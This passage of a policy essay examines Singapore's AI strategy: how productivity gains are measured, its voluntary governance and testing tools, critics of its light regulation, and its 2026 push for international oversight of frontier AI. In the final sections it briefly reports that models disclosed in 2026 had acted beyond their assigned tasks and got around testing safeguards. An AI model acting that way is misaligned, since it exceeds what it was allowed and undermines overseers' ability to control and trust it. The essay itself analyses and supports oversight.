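Critics object that most of these figures count activity. Tan Chong Huat and Tan Poh Hwee argued in The Straits Times in August 2026, in *Singapore has an AI strategy, but does it have a deployment plan?*, that Singapore had plenty of strategies and funding schemes, and that pilot projects show effort but not whether AI creates economic value. At a conference in Beijing the month before, the use of AI inside factories, transport networks and hospitals had impressed them. They wanted grants to lead to measurable adoption,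 and the national missions to produce working systems. Measuring adoption would be better than counting pilots, but it still wouldn't show whether AI creates economic value.

Lee Hong Chuang, a Member of Parliament, asked whether the government would judge the strategy by productivity growth instead of adoption. In its reply of 4 March 2026, MDDI (2026) said that the government tracked the productivity impact of its measures at the national level and would study how to use those assessments together with adoption rates. The ministry also said that it limits waste by approving some AI products and vendors in advance, paying for customised projects in stages as firms meet milestones, and making companies bear part of the cost. These rules should prevent some bad projects, but a firm can still gain little from a project that meets every milestone.

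By September, the trade ministry was more cautious about what it could measure. In *Written reply to PQ on Measuring productivity improvements*, Tan See Leng (2026) told He Ting Ru that officials measured process efficiency or labour productivity in the firms they supported, but that the schemes were too new to provide enough data. He added that sector-wide productivity could not isolate the effect of AI, because demand, skills and management also influence it. Both points are reasonable, but the second limits what MDDI could learn about AI from the national tracking it had described in March.

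The government's best evidence of results so far comes from MOM's *Adoption of AI Among Firms*, in which 70.7% of firms using AI reported better worker productivity. Those reporting gains make up about a fifth of all firms. The figure is based on their own impressions and does not show how large the gains were. A trade ministry study, *Measuring Firm-Level Artificial Intelligence Use and its Effects on Firm Performance*, used data up to 2024, before more capable AI agents spread. Tan See Leng (2026) summarised the study for Parliament in *Oral reply to PQs on Impact of global AI capital expenditure*, citing higher revenue and total employment among firms that used AI. He did not cite higher productivity, and a firm that sells more with more staff has not necessarily become more productive.

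The critics seem right that the government has not yet demonstrated results, though it is too early to conclude that there are none. Firms have to adopt AI before they can benefit from it, so it makes sense to track adoption in the first years. To measure the benefits, officials would need to follow supported firms for several years and compare their output per worker, profits and wages with those of similar firms that received no help. Companies that seek grants are probably more ambitious already, so firms that applied but joined later would make a fairer comparison group. Better results among the supported firms would be strong evidence against the critics' objection, but greater use of AI alone would not.

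## Risk, regulation and international rules

People will use AI as widely as Wong hopes only if they trust it, and he spent much of his 2023 speech on what could go wrong. He first discussed misuse through deepfakes, scams, cyber-attacks and misinformation, then turned to errors. A model may work well 99% of the time, he said, but the other 1% can "wreak havoc". The harm depends on the task. A civil servant can correct a bad draft reply to the public, but a doctor may discover a missed tumour too late. It also depends on volume, since a system with a 1% error rate makes 10,000 mistakes when it screens a million bank transactions.

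The specific dangers Wong listed were people misusing a tool and the tool making mistakes. He had forecast self-aware machines that make their own decisions, but he made little use of that forecast when discussing risk. He did not mention the obvious worry about such machines, which is that they might act against their makers' intentions.

In the strategy's section on a trusted environment, the Government of Singapore acknowledged "fears around the loss of control and existential risks" and said it was open to all perspectives. "For a start", it would concentrate on making models reliable and preventing misuse. It observed that international discussions of AI safety largely centred on reliability, including bias, errors and fit with human values. That was only partly true by December 2023. A month earlier, Singapore had signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit on frontier models,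 the most capable general-purpose systems. There was still a fair case for the government's priorities, since scams and biased models were already hurting people.

### The case for a "pragmatic balance"

Wong thought that imposing strict rules on AI at once would fail, as leaving social media mostly unregulated had. He said "everyone is paying the price" for that approach in cyber-bullying, poorer mental health among the young and fake news, which made strict rules for AI tempting. But he argued that nobody can predict the uses of such a general technology and that regulators could not keep up with them. He also said that requiring developers to prove a system would cause no harm before they could get a licence would probably "choke off all potential innovation".

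Wong concluded that Singapore needed a "pragmatic balance". Companies would try new products in regulatory sandboxes, where a regulator supervises them and relaxes some rules. The government would add guardrails against systemic risks and keep changing its rules as AI progressed.

Wong's licensing example is extreme, because no medicine or car could meet a standard of zero harm. Regulators ask instead for evidence that the risks are acceptable. Wong gave no argument against the many more moderate options, such as duties to test high-risk systems, report serious incidents and name a responsible person. Action 13 of the strategy favours "risk-based, tiered" measures adapted to each sector, and officials contrasted AI that improves a video game with AI that helps a manager choose whom to hire.

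His point about unpredictable uses is better, but it is mainly an argument against regulating the technology as a whole. Regulators already know that companies use AI to screen job applicants and read medical scans, and they can write rules for those uses without foreseeing all the others.

The comparison with social media is also a reason not to wait too long to regulate AI. Social media is hard to regulate now partly because billions of people and many businesses came to depend on it first. If the same could happen with AI, the government needs to know when to move from experiments to binding rules. Wong promised to be "agile and nimble" but did not say what level of harm, or what new capability, would lead to such rules.

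### Voluntary guidance and testing

Most of Singapore's AI safeguards have been voluntary. The government published the Model AI Governance Framework in 2019, a companion for generative AI in May 2024 and another for agentic AI in 2026. It says no other government had previously issued guidelines for agentic systems.

AI Verify, launched in 2022, gives companies both guidance and a way to test their AI systems. It covers 11 principles, including transparency and safety, and its software runs technical tests for three of them: fairness, explainability and robustness. The government later extended it to cover the risks of generative AI. The AI Verify Foundation, which had more than 250 corporate members by May 2026, also offers Project Moonshot, an open-source tool that combines standard benchmarks with red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave).

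The foundation also runs a Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in which independent firms test companies' generative and agentic applications for risks. By May 2026 they had tested 30 applications in 14 sectors, and officials had put the lessons into a starter kit for other developers. Companies seem to join more for the testing than for relief from rules, which makes sense because Singapore has no AI-specific law to relax. The sample is small and the companies that volunteer are probably among the more careful ones, so the results may improve the tests without showing much about companies that don't take part.

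Action 14 deals with security. In October 2024, officials published guidelines on securing AI systems. They also drafted an addendum on AI agents and, in 2025, launched a framework for assessing what agents can do and what could go wrong.

Regulators of particular industries have issued their own guidance. The Monetary Authority of Singapore consulted on AI risk management guidelines for finance in 2025, and the health authorities updated theirs in 2026. This guidance probably has more force than the general frameworks, because a bank or medical device maker already depends on its regulator's approval. It also comes closest to the tiered approach in Action 13.

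### The critics and the question of an AI law

At Davos in January 2025, Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong said Singapore applied a "very light touch in terms of regulation". In an essay for Issues in Science and Technology, Manoj Harjani doubted that this was enough. He thought discussions of AI governance dealt mostly with accidental harm, such as bias, and too little with people who deliberately attack or manipulate AI. As more systems depend on AI, attackers have more targets, and fooling a self-driving car or a face-recognition gate could do serious harm.

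Attackers will ignore both guidance and law, so the important rules are those for the owner of the car or the gate. Voluntary guidance lets owners decide how much to spend on defence, even though a successful attack also harms other people. This is a good reason for binding security duties for owners of critical systems. The 2024 guidelines show that officials had noticed the problem, but owners still have an incentive to spend too little. Harjani himself suggested extending some existing cybersecurity rules to AI, which would not require a general AI law.

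Harjani's second doubt was about artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Singapore had "assiduously avoided" the debate and concentrated on problems it could address at the time. Harjani thought countries needed to prepare now even if they disagreed about how likely it was. He did not say in his essay what Singapore should do, and a national law would have limited effect on a system that a company builds and runs abroad.

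*A Difficult Act to Maintain*, a reply to Harjani in *Issues in Science and Technology*, challenged the reasoning behind light regulation. It was written by the director of the Centre for Digital Law at Singapore Management University, whom Singapore Management University (2025) identified as Jason Grant Allen. He argued that the light touch is "itself a political and economic settlement". It reassures foreign investors, keeps capital and technology flowing through Singapore, and leaves private companies to build most of the infrastructure. He also rejected the idea that innovation needs protection from government, arguing that decades of public spending, much of it on American defence, had created the AI industry. He suggested that Singapore might need to give technology firms less freedom and harden its rules sector by sector.

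Allen is right that light regulation favours some parties over others. Wong's speech partly supports this point, since it both warned against overregulation and invited companies to set up AI centres in Singapore. Allen's historical argument is less convincing. Funding research is different from restricting products, so badly designed rules can still slow down an industry that public money created. Allen also did not identify a harm that Singapore's approach allowed and a stricter one would have prevented. His practical proposal is nevertheless modest and close to what Action 13 already permits.

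In the 2026 Update, the government said it "will not hesitate to regulate or legislate where necessary and effective", but that it has found it useful to test its assumptions first through voluntary frameworks, training and guidance for each sector. It is also assessing the need for "horizontal AI legislation", a single law covering AI across the economy, like the one the European Union passed in 2024, but it set no date for a decision.

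Trying voluntary rules first is reasonable if someone checks whether they work. The Update gives the number of applications tested and the number of foundation members, but not how many companies follow the Model AI Governance Framework or whether those that do have fewer failures. Without that information, officials will find it hard to tell when guidance has failed and a law is needed.

Singapore seems to have no general AI bill so far. None of the four bills the government introduced on 8 September 2026 was a general AI law, though the Digital Infrastructure Bill came closest to the subject (CNA's *Introduction of Government Bills*, 2026). A month later, Josephine Teo said officials were studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses (CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses*, 2026). Government agencies had not reported any cyber-attack by an unsupervised AI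 agent. On 4 November, Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state, told Parliament that the government was still developing safeguards and standards for agents with industry, regulators and foreign partners (AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?'*, 2026).

Liability is one of the hardest gaps to close. In 2023, officials promised to "establish clear responsibilities" for everyone in the AI supply chain. In May 2026, Wong was still asking who should be responsible for a wrong medical diagnosis or a fatal crash involving a self-driving car, VietnamPlus reported in *Singaporean PM calls for balance between AI safety, innovation*. Voluntary guidance can recommend how companies should divide responsibility, but if an injured patient sues, a court or a statute has to determine who is liable.

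### Global rules and the Singapore Consensus

Wong said in 2023 that AI governance should ideally be global, because AI is "decentralized and everywhere" and a single model's failure can have effects around the world. He recognized that this would be difficult because countries increasingly treated AI as a zero-sum contest that would give the winner a decisive strategic advantage. He proposed beginning with "like-minded countries" and building from there.

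Singapore had worked with the United States to make their AI governance frameworks compatible, which can spare companies from meeting two unrelated sets of requirements. GovInsider's *The UK's AI Safety Summit* reported that Singapore had also agreed to work with the UK's new AI Safety Institute on ways to evaluate frontier models. Wong was looking forward to a Southeast Asian guide on AI governance and ethics, due in February 2024 at a meeting of ASEAN's digital ministers that Singapore would chair. Under Action 15, officials planned to help the 108 members of the Forum of Small States, which Singapore convenes, build their own AI skills.

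Starting with friendly countries makes agreement easier. But if one failed model anywhere can cause harm everywhere, as Wong described, the rules eventually have to cover China and the United States, whose companies build most of the leading models. Singapore is better placed than most countries to talk to both, and counts both among its AI partners. Harjani thought working with both might be Singapore's most daunting challenge, because the two powers are restricting each other's access to their technology. By 2026 the Singapore government described AI governance as diverging, with strict rules in the EU and a turn towards deregulation in the United States.

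Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced in *Prime Minister Lawrence Wong's Participation in the Artificial Intelligence Seoul Summit* (2024) that Wong, who had recently become Prime Minister, would join the summit's online leaders' session on 21 May 2024. The South Korean president and the British prime minister had invited him.

Singapore's most distinctive contribution has been to scientific cooperation. In April 2025 it brought together more than 100 AI safety experts from 11 countries, who produced the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a shared list of technical problems for researchers to solve. These include building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks and keeping control of them after release. In *Strengthening global AI safety*, IMDA officials described the list as a response to concern that AI capabilities were outpacing people's ability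 to evaluate and govern them.

Research is a sensible place for rivals to start, because a better method for detecting dangerous behaviour helps every country, and nobody has to accept a limit on their own models to work on it. The Consensus covers research, so it does not restrain anyone. The government says that others have cited it internationally, but citations do not show whether laboratories or funders changed their priorities.

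A second meeting in May 2026 drew more than 100 people from 12 countries to identify new priorities, partly because of the spread of AI agents. Its supporters included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and Concordia AI, a safety organisation based in Beijing, so Singapore was still bringing Chinese and Western groups together. By hosting these meetings, officials engaged with the risks of advanced AI rather more than Harjani's essay suggests.

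### Human control and the change since 2023

In July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that their models had acted beyond their assigned tasks. Singapore's ministers then became more direct about regulation. In September, Teo said AI might eventually need a safety regime like civil aviation's, with layers of safeguards and standards (Lee, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*, 2026). A week later, Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, argued that countries with different rules could still avoid reckless competition by agreeing on evaluation and incident reporting (Lee, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*, 2026).

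On 22 September, Wong joined *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a declaration led by Finland and Norway. Its signatories warned that capable systems had recently got around testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. They called for transparent safety protocols from companies and common standards from governments. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) listed mandatory safety testing among the demands.

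Wong wrote that AI "must always remain under human control and oversight", according to AsiaOne's *AI holds huge promise, but humans must stay in control* (2026). The leaders of 19 other countries and the European Commission joined him. On the same day, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that warnings about AI safety were a hoax and that he would not stifle the industry's growth. His position is a serious obstacle to international oversight, because without the US government's help, an international body would struggle to verify what American laboratories do.

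Wong set out his own view at a business conference on 8 October. Devaraj reported that Wong divided AI safety into two parts. The first was the danger that people lose control of powerful autonomous systems, or that rogue actors use them for bioterrorism, cyber-attacks or weapons of mass destruction. He wanted international rules for this, perhaps under the UN, and welcomed an American move to set up a task force on the subject. The second was the use of AI in particular industries, where he thought requirements should vary. His example was self-driving cars, which Singapore is testing before introducing them gradually under regulatory oversight.

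The phrase "going rogue", which many people associate with these remarks, comes from the press. CNA's *'No boom is forever'* (2026) used it to summarise Wong's remarks about autonomous systems, whereas Devaraj's account uses "rogue" to describe people who might misuse such systems. Both reports include the worry about autonomous systems, so they differ only in wording.

Four days later, at an event held by the bank DBS, Wong called safety "non-negotiable" and said that people must remain accountable and make the critical decisions. He thought a binding global framework might be realistic only over time. Until then, he favoured independent governing boards and mandatory audits for frontier developers, according to AsiaOne's *Reskilling and upskilling workers amid AI adoption* (2026). Zaidi (2026), in *PM Wong calls for an independent global body to oversee AI policies*, described the proposal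 as one global watchdog that could audit AI systems and gradually tighten its requirements. Both arrangements involve compulsory checks on developers, but a watchdog would need governments to agree on its powers, whereas a single government could require boards and audits of the developers within its reach.

Wong made his most concrete proposal on 28 October, at an online meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) reported that he wanted interested countries to share information on serious failures and near misses, as airlines and aviation regulators do. The countries would first agree on categories of incident and what to share, then test secure ways of exchanging it before considering a wider scheme. Wong pointed out that most knowledge about the safety of frontier models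 comes from their developers, although governments and businesses that use the models also see them fail.

The pilot suits a small country, since Singapore can contribute what it learns as a user and can begin without a great power's permission. But aviation's reporting system is hard to copy. Airlines must report serious incidents, and independent investigators can examine the wreckage. An AI company that voluntarily reports a near miss may harm its reputation and help its competitors, and outsiders often cannot see enough of the system to work out what happened. The pilot would probably need to protect those who report, and eventually make reporting mandatory.

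Wong's view of AI risk has changed since 2023. The strategy document mentioned loss of control, but his own examples that year were scams and faulty predictions. By October 2026, loss of control was among the first dangers he raised. He had also warned in 2023 against imposing strict rules early, but by 2026 he wanted mandatory audits for frontier AI companies. He can defend both positions because the models have become more autonomous and he had always said that the rules should change with the technology.

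Wong's approach to AI within Singapore has changed much less. Companies there still work mainly under voluntary guidance and the rules of their own sector, while he wants mandatory checks on frontier developers, most of which are based abroad. This distinction makes sense if the most serious dangers come from building the most powerful models rather than from ordinary business use. But the strictest rules he proposes would also place little burden on Singapore's own companies. The government could show that it is willing to accept some of the burden by requiring independent audits of the frontier models used in its hospitals, banks and public services, without waiting for a global agreement.
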